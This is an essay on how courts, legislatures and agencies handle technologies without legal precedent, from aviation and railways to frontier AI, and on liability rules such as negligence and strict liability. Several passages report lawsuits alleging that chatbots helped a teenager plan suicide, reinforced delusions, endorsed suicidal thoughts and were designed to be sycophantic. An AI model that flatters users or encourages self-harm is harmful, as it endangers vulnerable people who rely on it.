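# Making law and setting acceptable risk for technologies without precedent

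## What it means for a technology to lack legal precedent

A technology lacks legal precedent when no statute was written with it in mind, no court has ruled on it, and lawyers disagree about which existing rules cover it. Railways were in this position in the 1830s, aircraft in the early twentieth century, and genetic engineering in the 1970s. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is the main case today. Legislators, judges, regulators and company boards then have to decide which legal rules govern the technology and how much danger from it people should accept.

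Aviation is one example. In June 1942 the US government leased a municipal airport in North Carolina, and military aircraft began flying low over the Causby family's neighbouring chicken farm. According to the U.S. Supreme Court in *United States v. Causby* (1946), the flight path to one runway crossed the property at 83 feet, 67 feet above the house and 18 feet above the tallest tree. Pilots used that path for only 4% of take-offs and 7% of landings, but by the Court's account the flights killed about 150 chickens and ruined the business.

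The family sued for compensation, relying on an old common-law doctrine that whoever owns the ground owns the air above it without limit. Justice William O. Douglas called the dispute "a case of first impression", meaning that no earlier court had decided the question. Read literally, the doctrine would have made every flight across the country a series of trespasses, and the U.S. Supreme Court held that it "has no place in the modern world". The government took an equally extreme position, arguing that a landowner has no claim to air he has not built in. According to the Federalist Society, an American lawyers' organisation, the justices held by five votes to two that the flights had taken some of the family's property. They sent the case back to a lower court to establish whether the government had acquired a permanent or a temporary right to fly there.

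That ruling dealt with ownership. Federal rules on minimum safe altitudes already covered the separate question of how low an aircraft may safely pass over a house, and 83 feet was far below those minimums. The two questions could have had different answers, since a perfectly safe flight can still take somebody's property and a dangerous one may not infringe any property right.

### Courts, legislatures and agencies

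Courts consider a new technology only when somebody brings a dispute. The judge works out the reasons behind established rules and extends those reasons to the new facts, often by analogy with an earlier case. A legislature can act before a dispute arises and write one rule for everybody. Agencies use powers given to them by a legislature to issue detailed rules, grant or refuse licences, and inspect. Andrew Askland describes this division of labour in his introduction to Marchant, Allenby and Herkert's *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), and adds that all three branches go wrong in the same way when they misunderstand the facts.

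Both courts and legislatures had to deal with railways. English judges had to decide whether an agreement about a railway across someone's land created a lasting property right, and Bennett Moses (2007), in *Why Have a Theory of Law and Technological Change?*, cites two rulings, from 1834 and 1842, that reached different results on related agreements. Carriers' old duty to deliver goods to the customer's premises made no sense for trains, which could not leave their tracks. In 1893 the US Congress passed a railway safety statute. According to Novak (2022), in *Willard Hurst, Technological Change, and the Transformation of American Public Law*, the American legal historian Willard Hurst concluded from such episodes that problems created by machines increasingly called for statutes, and for public money to run the agencies that administered them, in place of judge-made law.

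Bennett Moses sorts the legal trouble that follows a new technology into four types, and her examples from assisted reproduction make them easy to tell apart:

- People may want a special law to restrict or encourage the technology, as some did on health grounds with in vitro fertilisation.
- Nobody may know how an existing rule applies. Was an embryo in a laboratory a person, property, or something else?
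- A rule may catch too much or too little because its drafters never imagined the new conduct. At least one court held that a woman who used donor sperm had committed adultery, while in most places "stealing" an embryo carried no criminal penalty.
- A rule may rest on a premise that no longer holds, which was the fate of the doctrine in *Causby*.

### Control before harm and liability after it

A government can restrain a dangerous activity in advance through bans, licences, design standards and inspections. It can also leave people free to act and make them pay if they hurt someone. The prospect of paying gives people a reason to be careful, so the second approach can also prevent harm.

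The two main forms of liability are negligence and strict liability. Negligence covers harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. For example, a railway that leaves a broken crossing gate unrepaired for a month must pay for a collision that results. Strict liability applies however careful the defendant was, so a firm whose stored explosives destroy neighbouring houses must pay for them even if it took every known precaution. In a negligence case, a judge who decides what care was reasonable also decides how much danger was tolerable.

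*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) gives the standard account of when to use liability and when to use regulation. It names four considerations: whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the danger, whether the party at fault could pay for the harm in full, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. To see why ability to pay matters, suppose a company worth $10 million has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 billion of damage. The expected harm is $1 million, but the company can lose only the $10 million it has, so its own expected loss is $10,000. If it considers only its own finances, it will not spend $20,000 on a precaution that would prevent the full $1 million of expected harm.

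Regulators have a different weakness in that they seldom know an activity as well as the people who run it. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) concludes that neither liability nor regulation is always better and that using both is generally best. Shavell thought direct constraints had to provide much of the control over activities with serious hazards to health or the environment.

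Risk here means the probability of a harm combined with its severity. A 1 in 100 chance of losing $1,000 and a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $100,000 have the same expected cost, $10, though few people would feel the same about them. For deaths, regulators distinguish individual risk, the yearly chance that one exposed person dies, from societal risk, the yearly chance of an event that kills many. Suppose a chemical plant has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill all 1,000 of its neighbours. Each neighbour's individual risk is 1 in 100,000. If 1,000 people who work alone each have the same yearly chance of a fatal fall, their individual risk and the expected number of deaths are the same as for the neighbours. The plant's societal risk is higher, however, because a single explosion would kill all 1,000 people. Whether that difference should count, and by how much,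 depends on the test of acceptable risk a regulator adopts, such as ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable").

### The Collingridge dilemma

Controlling a technology before it does harm requires some idea of what the harm will be. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described this difficulty in 1980. People can still control a technology while it is young, but they know too little about its effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

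*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article by the legal scholar Edward Parson, explains that a technology's early designs keep changing, and that its effects show only once firms have sold products in volume and people have adjusted their lives to them. By then, companies, workers and customers have an interest in keeping the technology as it is. For example, manufacturers put millions of polluting cars on the road before anyone began to clean them up.

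Collingridge's dilemma does not always hold. He considered nuclear power its strongest example, yet the United States has had one large commercial reactor failure, at Three Mile Island in 1979, with a projected death toll of zero. Parson attributes this record to conditions that made control easier. There are few reactors, technically competent organisations run them, engineers can build in several layers of protection, and hardly anybody opposes strict safety rules in principle. Regulators could therefore insist on heavy precaution without fully understanding how a reactor might fail. Early experiments with recombinant DNA (splicing genes from one organism into another) raised fears of a runaway organism, a risk nobody could quantify. Scientists observed a moratorium while experts assessed the danger, then resumed under tighter laboratory rules, and the feared catastrophe did not come. Parson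 cautions that a few decades without a disaster are weak evidence about an event that might come once in a thousand years, and that the DNA researchers may have judged well or may simply have been lucky.

Collingridge himself thought control was possible. He advised choosing technologies that people can correct, which meant keeping several technical options open, preferring many small units to a few very large ones, and favouring designs that tolerate mistakes. Genus and Stirling say later writers cite this advice less than the dilemma.

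### The pacing problem and the case for old law

Collingridge's theme is ignorance, while Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, writes about speed. The pacing problem, as he put it in ASU News' *Exploring the intersection of law and technology* (2024), is that "technology will always move faster than any legal text". His chapter *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011) makes the stronger claim that legal institutions are, if anything, getting slower, because legislatures are gridlocked, agencies are stuck in their own procedures and courts move slowly. As a result, some problems fall under obsolete rules and others get no meaningful oversight.

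A law can become outdated even without exotic technology. Marchant and colleagues describe a statute in which the US Congress tied the clean-up duties of polluted areas to a particular ozone standard and made no allowance for the standard changing. The same statute ordered the Environmental Protection Agency to revise that standard periodically, so it was bound to become outdated.

Slow lawmaking and ignorance about a new technology are separate problems, and solving one would not solve the other. Even a parliament that could legislate overnight would not know what to forbid in a technology's first years, and a slow parliament can fail to act on a harm that everybody understands.

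Either trouble arises less often than talk of a race between law and technology suggests, according to Bennett Moses. Traffic rules continued to apply when cars acquired electric windows. A Massachusetts court readily treated a name typed at the end of an email as a signature because earlier judges had accepted typed names on telegrams. In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), Bennett Moses criticizes the image of law losing a race because it treats law and technology as single objects whose positions can be measured, when the real problems are particular rules that fail in different ways.

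Dickinson (2026) makes a more combative version of this argument in *Law Proofing the Future*. He argues that contract, tort and criminal law can already govern generative AI much as they governed earlier inventions. In his view, new statutes tend to follow a cycle of wonder, fear and legislation. He argues that they protect established firms, which have the most influence over the drafting, and set rules before anyone has settled which questions the rules should answer. He would leave most of the adjustment to judges, case by case.

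This argument is persuasive for harms such as fraud or defective products, which recur, injure identifiable people and usually leave someone able to pay. Judges see many such cases and can refine the rule as they go. The argument is much less persuasive where the first accident might be the worst one, because a court can't award damages until an injury has occurred. Dickinson also relies on the early half of Collingridge's dilemma, which is that lawmakers know too little about a new technology to regulate it well. The late half weakens his case, because the interests that will resist correction keep growing while lawmakers wait to learn more.

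### New in kind, new in scale, and frontier AI

Whether a technology lacks legal precedent depends on what is new about it. A technology is new only in scale when it does a familiar thing faster, more cheaply or in greater quantity. Bennett Moses's example is the electric can opener, which required no change to any law. A technology is new in kind when it makes possible conduct or objects that nobody previously had to classify, such as the embryo outside the body, which in vitro fertilisation made possible. Newness has to be judged for each technology rather than for a whole industry. *Experimental Technology & The Principles of Engineering Ethics* reserves the word "experimental" for technology with little operating experience, and notes that even a bridge can be close to experimental if engineers use new materials or put it to a new purpose.

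For decisions about acceptable risk, how a technology causes harm matters more than how new it is. An unfamiliar machine that emits a familiar pollutant raises few new questions. Chlorofluorocarbons were harder to deal with because industry was already using them at scale when chemists discovered in the 1970s that they destroy stratospheric ozone. Parson finds that newly discovered mechanisms of harm predict delay and conflict better than new technologies do. Widespread use can also create a new kind of hazard. One car's exhaust is a nuisance, but the exhaust from a city's cars reacts in sunlight to form smog, a hazard nobody had identified until the 1950s.

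Existing law fits some uses of frontier AI, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, better than others. A fraudster who writes letters with a chatbot is committing an old crime at greater volume, and the law of fraud covers it. It is harder to apply existing law to a system that pursues a task for hours without a person choosing each step.

Several features make AI awkward to regulate. The same model can draft a contract, write software and answer a medical question, so it falls under many agencies at once. Marchant (2019), in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that some concerns, including mass unemployment and the existential risk from a future superintelligence, were outside every existing agency's remit. Parson lists AI among the technologies whose single name covers very different activities, which can lead legislators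 to write rules that cover too much or too little. The models also change quickly, so a rule written for current systems may not cover those released a year later.

The accident record is also thin. Aviation authorities can learn from decades of logged near misses, but frontier models have been in wide use for only a few years, and none has yet caused a disaster on the scale that worries people most. Such a disaster could cause more damage than any developer is able to pay for, and in Shavell's analysis, liability is least effective in that situation.

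The conditions that helped in regulating reactors and recombinant DNA apply only partly to frontier AI. A small number of companies train the most capable models, so regulators have few places to inspect, as with reactors, but millions of people use the models. Public agencies could restrain the DNA experiments largely because they funded the research, whereas private companies pay for most frontier AI. With so few past harms to count, developers and regulators cannot yet measure the risk, so they rely instead on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger set safety measures.

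## Deciding whether existing law already fits

Most new machines raise no new legal problem, so the first step is to check whether a given machine does. Bennett Moses recalls a Vermont justice of the peace who could not decide a case about a butter churn because there was no law specifically about churns. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes mocked him, since the ordinary rules on property and damage apply to churns without mentioning them.

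A quick way to check whether existing law fits is to describe the dispute with an older technology in place of the new one. Bennett Moses takes an example from the legal scholar James Boyle, whom journalists used to ask for the "Internet angle" on ordinary crimes. If a murderer lures his victim by email, the law of murder applies just as it would if he had telephoned. Bennett Moses counts a 1999 New South Wales decision among the rulings that wrongly assumed the Internet must change the law. The court refused an injunction against online defamation because defamation laws vary between jurisdictions.

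### Four diagnoses

If the substitution does change the answer, the next step is to decide which of Bennett Moses's four types of problem this is, because each needs a different fix. Railways and chatbots provide examples of all four.

Some conduct needs a rule of its own. Trains injured so many railway workers that in 1893 Congress required automatic couplers and power brakes. California's Companion Chatbot Law, which took effect in 2026, is one such rule for AI. According to Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'*, the parents of a 13-year-old girl relied on it when they sued Google, alleging that its Gemini chatbot had helped her plan a suicide she did not attempt. They also brought five claims under older law, including defective design, failure to warn and negligence, so even in this case the new statute only added to existing law.

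Lawyers may instead disagree about what an existing rule means for the new conduct. Judges in Illinois had to decide whether a railway line was a public highway or private property, because the answer affected who paid when a train injured a farmer's animals. The state's supreme court first treated the line as a public highway, so the railway had no duty to fence it. A later decision treated the line as private property, and Bennett Moses notes that the railway won that case too. Computer-generated text creates similar doubt in copyright law, because the word "author" no longer refers to one obvious person. An authoritative ruling or a short amendment can settle this kind of problem.

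Even a clear rule can cover too much or too little. The duty of carriers to deliver to the customer's door became too broad once it applied to trains. A Florida criminal statute may be too narrow. It punishes "a person" who intentionally simulates a sexual act live over an online service while a child under 16 is watching, and its drafters presumably had an adult with a webcam in mind. A chatbot that exchanges sexual messages with a 14-year-old might do comparable harm, but it is not a person, and a typed message may not count as a simulated act. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a Florida federal judge let a claim under this statute proceed, but only because neither side had argued the point in detail. If the statute turns out not to cover chatbots, the legislature will have to decide whether to extend it.

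Finally, a rule may rest on a premise that is no longer true. Property law used to treat a right to cross someone's land as personal to its holder unless the holder owned property nearby. As Bennett Moses explains, that assumption made little sense when the holder was a railway company. Publishing law assumes that somebody can read the text before it goes out. The free-speech organisation FIRE points out in *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* that an AI developer can't check every sentence the way a newspaper can. But showing that a premise has failed doesn't settle what the new rule should be. FIRE concludes that broad liability would push developers into closing off whole subjects, while a bereaved parent could argue from the same fact that a company unable to check what its chatbot tells children should keep children off it.

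Whether existing law fits has to be decided for each use of a technology, because one technology can fall into several legal categories. Railway companies were at once property owners, common carriers and operators of dangerous machines. General-purpose AI models also fall into several categories, and a model that acts as an agent raises further questions about responsibility for its acts.

### How courts use analogy

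Judges resolve most doubts about new technology by analogy. The judge finds an earlier case, identifies the feature that justified its result, and checks whether the new case shares it. Email signatures passed this test because a name typed under an email serves the same purpose as one typed under a telegram.

Sometimes no available analogy gives an acceptable result. In *Davis v. Davis*, a divorcing couple in Tennessee disputed who should control their frozen embryos. The trial judge compared the embryos to children and awarded them to the wife, reasoning that this served the embryos' best interests. An appeals court ordered joint control. The Tennessee Supreme Court then held that embryos were neither persons nor property, though they deserved special respect, and decided the case by weighing what each former spouse stood to gain or lose.

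The early tort cases (claims for compensation for injury) on automobiles, aircraft, radio and television, and Tasers show five recurring patterns:

- The first lawsuits may be unlike the ones that come later, yet the rules they produce are surprisingly durable.
- Judges often decide these first cases by analogies that rely on similarity of form, and such analogies wear badly.
- It is hard to separate a technology's unreasonable risks from the benefits people expect of it.
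- Early adopters have more trouble identifying a claim and winning it than people who are hurt after the technology has found a mainstream audience.
- Few people sue at first, because neither they nor their lawyers know whether the law gives them a claim.

Courts may therefore build lasting rules from a small and unusual sample of disputes. Chatbot lawsuits were scarce only briefly. FIRE cites a tracker that counts nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers, but the sample may still be unusual. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) describes twelve cases against OpenAI that a California court coordinated in February 2026. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, not that it made everyday factual errors or gave bad business advice. A rule that judges develop for vulnerable people in long emotional conversations could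 later apply to a tool that summarises contracts.

In its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), submitted in *Garcia*, FIRE warns that early rulings on new media can become accepted "defaults" for decades. FIRE wanted an appeals court to step in quickly, so the warning served its argument, but the history of tort law supports the warning.

### What survived *Causby*

In *Causby*, a dispute over military flights above a chicken farm, the Supreme Court rejected the old rule that a landowner owns all the air above his land, but kept the rule's protection for the use of land. A landowner still controls the air immediately above the ground, because otherwise nobody could safely build, plant a tree or even run a fence. He also owns as much of the space above as he can use in connection with the land, whether or not he has built anything in it. The air higher up is a public highway.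 Flights take a landowner's property only if they are so low and so frequent that they interfere directly and immediately with his enjoyment of the land.

Congress had already given the public a right to travel through navigable airspace, so the justices only had to decide how much of an old property right could exist alongside that policy, rather than invent a policy for aviation themselves. They also declined to say at what height private airspace ends. That left later courts free to deal with aircraft nobody had yet built, but it meant landowners and pilots had to argue over each new case.

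### *Olmstead*, *Katz* and the wrong analogy

Wiretapping shows how long a poor analogy can last. Roy Olmstead ran a large liquor-smuggling operation in Seattle during Prohibition. Federal agents tapped his telephone lines for months without a warrant. They made the connections in streets and in the basement of an office building so that they never entered the suspects' own premises. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches of people, houses, papers and effects. In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), the Supreme Court held, five to four, that the agents had not searched anything. Chief Justice William Howard Taft reasoned that telephone wires were no more part of a person's house than the highways they ran beside.

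Justice Louis Brandeis dissented and compared a telephone call to a sealed letter, which the Court had protected in the mail since 1878. Taft's comparison, based on where the wire was, was also accurate as a description, but Brandeis's addressed what people used the wire for, which was what mattered to anyone who wanted a private conversation.

The Court changed its mind in *Katz v. United States* (1967). FBI agents had attached a listening device to the outside of a public telephone booth in Los Angeles that Charles Katz used to pass on betting information. They had not entered the booth, so under *Olmstead* there was no search. The Court held that the Fourth Amendment "protects people, not places" and dropped the requirement of physical intrusion. Justice John Marshall Harlan, who agreed with the result, proposed the test that later courts adopted. It depends on whether the person expected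 privacy and whether society regards that expectation as reasonable.

Taft's analogy lasted 39 years, although Congress restricted wiretapping by statute in 1934. His rule was easy to apply, since a policeman knows whether he has gone through a door. Harlan's test requires a judgment about which expectations are reasonable each time a new device appears, and people can disagree about that in good faith.

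### The law of the horse

If old rules can usually be stretched to fit, a separate body of law for each technology looks unnecessary. Frank Easterbrook, a US federal appeals judge, made this objection at a 1996 conference on the law of cyberspace. Courts have decided many cases about horse sales, horse kicks, racehorse licensing and veterinary care. He argued that a course on these cases, "the law of the horse", would teach students very little because the answers come from contract, tort and other general subjects. He also doubted that legislators could tailor good rules to a technology they barely understood, and preferred clear general rules, well-defined property rights and arrangements that let people bargain.

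Lawrence Lessig, then a professor at Harvard, replied in 1999 that there was something general to learn from cyberspace. He argued that law is only one of four constraints on behaviour, along with social norms, prices and "architecture", the way the physical or technical world is built. Online, the architecture is software, which its owners can rewrite. A government can therefore change what people do online by regulating how companies write the software. For example, a shopkeeper can usually see that a customer is a child, but the operator of a 1990s website could not, so a government could require the software to check age.

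Bennett Moses agrees with Easterbrook that reading only cases about technology would be a bad way to learn law. She thinks technologies are still worth comparing, because railway lawyers and fertility lawyers face the same four problems and seldom learn from each other. Easterbrook's advice is sound for an ordinary contract or fraud, where the technology is incidental. Lessig's reply is stronger when the harm depends on how a company designed its system, which is the issue in several of the chatbot lawsuits.

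### Naming the technology in a statute

A legislature writing a new rule must decide whether to name the technology. Naming it makes people's duties clear, but the rule becomes outdated. In the 1930s the US federal rules on what litigants must disclose to each other listed documents, letters, photographs and other "tangible things". By 1970 so many businesses kept records on computers that the rule-makers amended the list to include electronic data.

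Technology-neutral drafting describes the result the legislature wants without naming a technology. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart gave the example of a ban on vehicles in a park. Bennett Moses imagines silent, harmless "bubble cars", which the ban would needlessly exclude, and noisy "hover cars", which might escape it by flying overhead. Banning noise that disturbs other visitors instead would deal correctly with both. However, visitors would have to guess how much noise is too much, and the park might have to cancel a political rally that the council wanted to allow.

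Technology-neutral wording can also fail. The Americans with Disabilities Act protects workers who have a condition that "limits" a major life activity, and it mentions no medical technology. Genetic tests later let employers learn that a healthy worker might fall ill. The Supreme Court's reading of the present tense in "limits" appeared to leave such workers unprotected, and in 2008 Congress passed a separate statute on genetic discrimination.

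Better drafting can only partly solve this problem. Hart argued that a word like "vehicle" has doubtful cases at its edges, and a careful drafter can deal with bicycles and roller skates by listing them. But the philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued that no definition can anticipate everything nobody has yet imagined, and new technology raises doubts of this kind. Bennett Moses concludes that legislators should stop looking for neutral statutes and aim for a legal system that keeps treating technologies fairly as they change, with agencies, courts and law reform bodies each able to correct the rules.

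Her conclusion allows for both technology-neutral and technology-specific rules. Neutral rules suit wrongs such as fraud, which people can commit with many different tools. When a hazard comes from one type of machine, such as a railway coupler, a specific rule is suitable as long as an agency can update its details without a new statute.

### Is a chatbot's output a product, a service or speech?

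In the United States, whether a court classifies a technology's output as a product, a service or speech can decide who wins a lawsuit. A company is strictly liable for a defective product, but a person injured by a poor service generally has to prove negligence. If the output is speech, the First Amendment limits the damages a court may award, because the Supreme Court held in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) that a court order to pay damages is an act of government.

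Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, whose app Character.AI lets people talk with invented characters, after her 14-year-old son Sewell killed himself. She also sued Google, alleging it had supplied technology for the app. In May 2025 a federal trial judge in Florida ruled on the companies' motions to dismiss. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they could support a claim.

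The companies had some helpful precedents on the product question. FIRE describes *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, in which two people needed liver transplants after picking and eating mushrooms that a reference book had called safe. The appeals court held that a book's paper and print may be a product but its ideas are not. Another appeals court used similar reasoning to reject a mother's claim that the game Dungeons & Dragons had caused her son's suicide. But a Florida state court had treated the Lyft app as a product in a case where the plaintiff said the app's design had distracted a driver and caused a crash.

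The judge in *Garcia* also separated the complaints about content from those about design. The content complaints concerned what the characters said about sex and suicide. The design complaints were that the app did not confirm users' ages, lacked reporting tools, gave its characters human mannerisms and did not let users block indecent material. She held that Character.AI is a product to the extent that the claims arise from defects in the app, but not to the extent that they arise from the ideas or expressions within it.

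The line between design and content is harder to draw for a chatbot than for a ride-hailing app. A missing age check is clearly a feature of the software. A character's human mannerisms are also a design choice, but users encounter them only through the character's words. The same is true of the "sycophantic design" alleged in the California cases against OpenAI, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. On social media, other people write most of the posts and the company designs the feed. Because a chatbot company's own model generates the words, the distinction may prove to be an analogy of form.

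Character Technologies sought free-speech protection by comparing its characters to those in video games and its conversations to social media, both of which the Supreme Court has protected. The judge replied that the question was how the app resembled those media, not whether it did. The Court protected video games because they communicate ideas through plot, dialogue and music, and social media companies because they choose which posts to include. The judge drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's 2024 opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice*, in which Barrett asked whether any human makes an expressive choice when a platform lets a language model decide which posts are hateful. The judge accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech at that stage.

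The lawyers also argued about *Miles v. City Council of Augusta* (1983), in which a federal appeals court remarked that Blackie, a cat whose owners exhibited him as able to talk, was not a person with free-speech rights. The National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* reports that Garcia called the decision a large obstacle for the company, while the company called it misplaced. The comparison shows that a chatbot has no rights of its own, as the judge noted, but it helps little in determining the rights of the person reading the chatbot's answers.

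The speech ruling attracted criticism. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman described the judge as "clearly uncomfortable wrestling with the legal frontiers". FIRE objected that she had presumed the output was not expressive and had overlooked some of the people whose rights were at stake. FIRE has a point about readers, who can learn an idea from a sentence regardless of what produced it. But a right to receive information would not obviously excuse a company from checking whether its users are children.

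Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* reports that the parties in *Garcia* settled before any ruling on the merits, so no higher court resolved these disputes. The court's earlier ruling therefore has limited authority, although later social media decisions also separate design from content. According to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*, a California judge in June 2026 upheld a jury verdict against Meta and YouTube, finding substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed the plaintiff regardless of the content shown there. Meta said it expected to win on appeal. Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law* reports that, in a separate case, a federal judge refused to block California's restrictions on algorithmic feeds for children and told the companies that algorithms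 that show users "interesting" content are not protected speech.

AI companies still dispute that their chatbots are products. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" in its filings in the coordinated California cases, according to National Law Review. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI told a Florida federal court that ChatGPT cannot be a product. The court was hearing three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. Google has argued that product liability does not suit a chatbot's changing outputs (Mealey's, *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says*, 2026).

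Plaintiffs could win the argument about the label and still lose their cases. In a case about online gambling, a federal court in New York dismissed product claims based on addiction because the state's law requires a physical injury.

In Bennett Moses's terms this is mostly a problem of uncertainty. The law has rules for products, services and speech, and lawyers disagree about which of them apply to which part of a chatbot. Some older doctrines avoid this difficulty because they apply whether or not the chatbot is a product. The *Garcia* judge allowed a negligence claim, reasoning that releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk which the defendants could control. Eight state attorneys general used consumer law in October 2026. Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) report in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* that each sued OpenAI in a state court, alleging that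 it had marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that exposed children to serious risks. A company can mislead its customers about a service as easily as about a product, though OpenAI may still argue that the First Amendment protects what the chatbot writes.

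## Choosing a liability rule for harms without a record

Once a court accepts that people can sue over a new technology, a legislator or judge has to decide whether the maker pays for all the harm it causes or only for harm caused by carelessness. They also have to decide which company pays, whether to cap the amount, and who must carry insurance. Accident statistics help with all of these decisions for cars or lawnmowers. Without them, legislators and judges have to ask how well each rule works when nobody knows the probability of harm.

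### Negligence and the Learned Hand test

In January 1944 a barge carrying flour broke loose in New York Harbor, struck a tanker and sank. The man employed to look after it had been ashore for 21 hours. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), the federal appeals judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner should have kept someone on board. He compared the burden of the precaution (B) with the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). If B is less than P × L, a person who skips the precaution is negligent.

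Suppose an AI developer could spend $2 million on a safeguard that would entirely prevent a $1 billion accident. Whether the law requires the safeguard depends on the probability:

| Probability of the accident | Expected loss (P × L) | Is the $2 million safeguard required? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $100,000 | No |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 million | No |
| 1 in 500 | $2 million | Break-even |
| 1 in 100 | $10 million | Yes |

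An airline could look up how often a part fails. For a new AI model, one expert might put the probability of harm at 1 in 10,000 and another at 1 in 100, and neither could prove the other wrong. The plaintiff has the burden of proof, so she loses unless she persuades the jury that the probability was above 1 in 500. Negligence law therefore tends to leave victims uncompensated when the probability of harm is unknown.

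Hindsight, however, makes people more likely to find negligence. In a 1995 experiment by the psychologists Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, only about a quarter of people deciding in advance thought the risk of a flood justified a city's paying for a precaution. Among people who heard that the flood had happened, more than half found the city negligent for not taking the precaution.

A developer can't escape liability by showing that its competitors were equally careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tugs carried radios at the time.

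In negligence cases, courts also examine how carefully a company did something, and seldom whether it should have done it at all. The law professor Gabriel Weil points out in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that US courts do not count refraining from building or deploying an AI system as a reasonable precaution. If nobody yet knows how to make a model safe, the plaintiff may be unable to name a precaution the company should have taken.

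### What strict liability changes

Under strict liability, the developer in the example pays the $1 billion whether the probability was 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100. The developer, rather than the court, has to estimate that probability, and it usually knows more about its own model than a jury could learn in a trial. If it thinks the probability is above 1 in 500, it expects to save money by buying the safeguard. It also has a reason to release fewer risky models, because each release adds to its expected liability.

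However, a developer that underestimates the danger will skip the safeguard under either rule. Another objection is that strict liability makes a company pay for all the harm it does, while it receives only part of the benefit. If a model helps doctors find a cure, most of the gain goes to patients. Charging the developer for every injury could stop it from releasing a model that does more good than harm. This is a good argument against strict liability for ordinary AI mistakes. It is weaker for a disaster whose harm could exceed everything the company owns, since the company would not pay for all of it anyway.

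### From *Rylands* to *Greenman*

English judges made the best-known strict liability rule in a case about a flooded coal mine. John Rylands, a Lancashire mill owner, hired contractors to build a reservoir. They found old mine shafts beneath the site and did not seal them properly. In December 1860 the water burst through and flooded Thomas Fletcher's mine. Rylands had not known about the shafts and had not been careless himself, but the courts made him pay for the damage.

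Justice Colin Blackburn reasoned from older cases about straying cattle. Since a farmer is liable for the crops his straying cattle eat, he argued, a person who collects something on his land that is likely to cause harm if it escapes should be liable for that harm. The House of Lords upheld the result in *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), though Lord Cairns confined the rule to "non-natural" uses of land. Some American courts rejected the rule. When a paper mill's steam boiler exploded onto a neighbour's property, New York's highest court refused in 1873 to make the owner pay without proof of negligence, reasoning that everyone benefits from machinery and must accept some of its risks.

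English courts faced the same choice over sparks from railway engines, and their answer depended on whether Parliament had authorised the engines. In *Vaughan v. Taff Vale Railway* (1860), sparks set fire to a wood, but the company did not have to pay because Parliament had authorised its locomotives and it had taken every known precaution. In 1868 a Welsh railway lost a similar case despite its precautions, because its statute had not authorised steam engines. A government that licenses a technology may therefore weaken the claims of people the technology injures, unless the statute deals with liability.

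Legislatures later settled the matter for many landowners. In 1840 Massachusetts made railways liable for every fire their engines caused, and let them insure the property along their lines. In 1905 the British Parliament gave farmers a right to compensation for crops burned by authorised engines, but limited each claim to £100. Both statutes made it easier to recover damages and gave the railways some way to manage the cost.

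Liability for products took longer to develop. *The Tort Revolution* (Drake, 2010) describes a Missouri farm worker called Heizer, who died when a new threshing machine broke apart and a piece struck his head. His widow sued the manufacturer and lost in 1892 because the farmer, not Heizer, had bought the machine. A manufacturer owed a duty only to the people it had contracted with, unless the product was inherently dangerous, like a poisonous drug. The court thought that a thresher, like a handsaw, was not inherently dangerous.

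This rule went back to *Winterbottom v. Wright* (1842), in which English judges feared a flood of lawsuits if anyone hurt by a defective coach could sue the person who had contracted to maintain it. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), Judge Benjamin Cardozo of New York's highest court abandoned the rule for most purposes. Donald MacPherson had bought a Buick from a dealer, and a wooden wheel collapsed while he was driving. Buick had bought the wheel from another firm and had not inspected it properly. Cardozo held that a manufacturer must make a product carefully, whether or not there is a contract, if the product will be dangerous when negligently made and the manufacturer knows that people other than the buyer will use it.

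In *The Thrust of Tort Law Part III*, Green (1962) judged that no decision had extended tort law further, and that the litigation had far exceeded what the judges of 1842 feared. In one of Green's examples, a gas heater exploded and seriously burned an Iowa woman. The heater's maker had supplied a replacement valve from another manufacturer, still in its packaging. The state supreme court held that the heater's maker should have unpacked and tested the valve.

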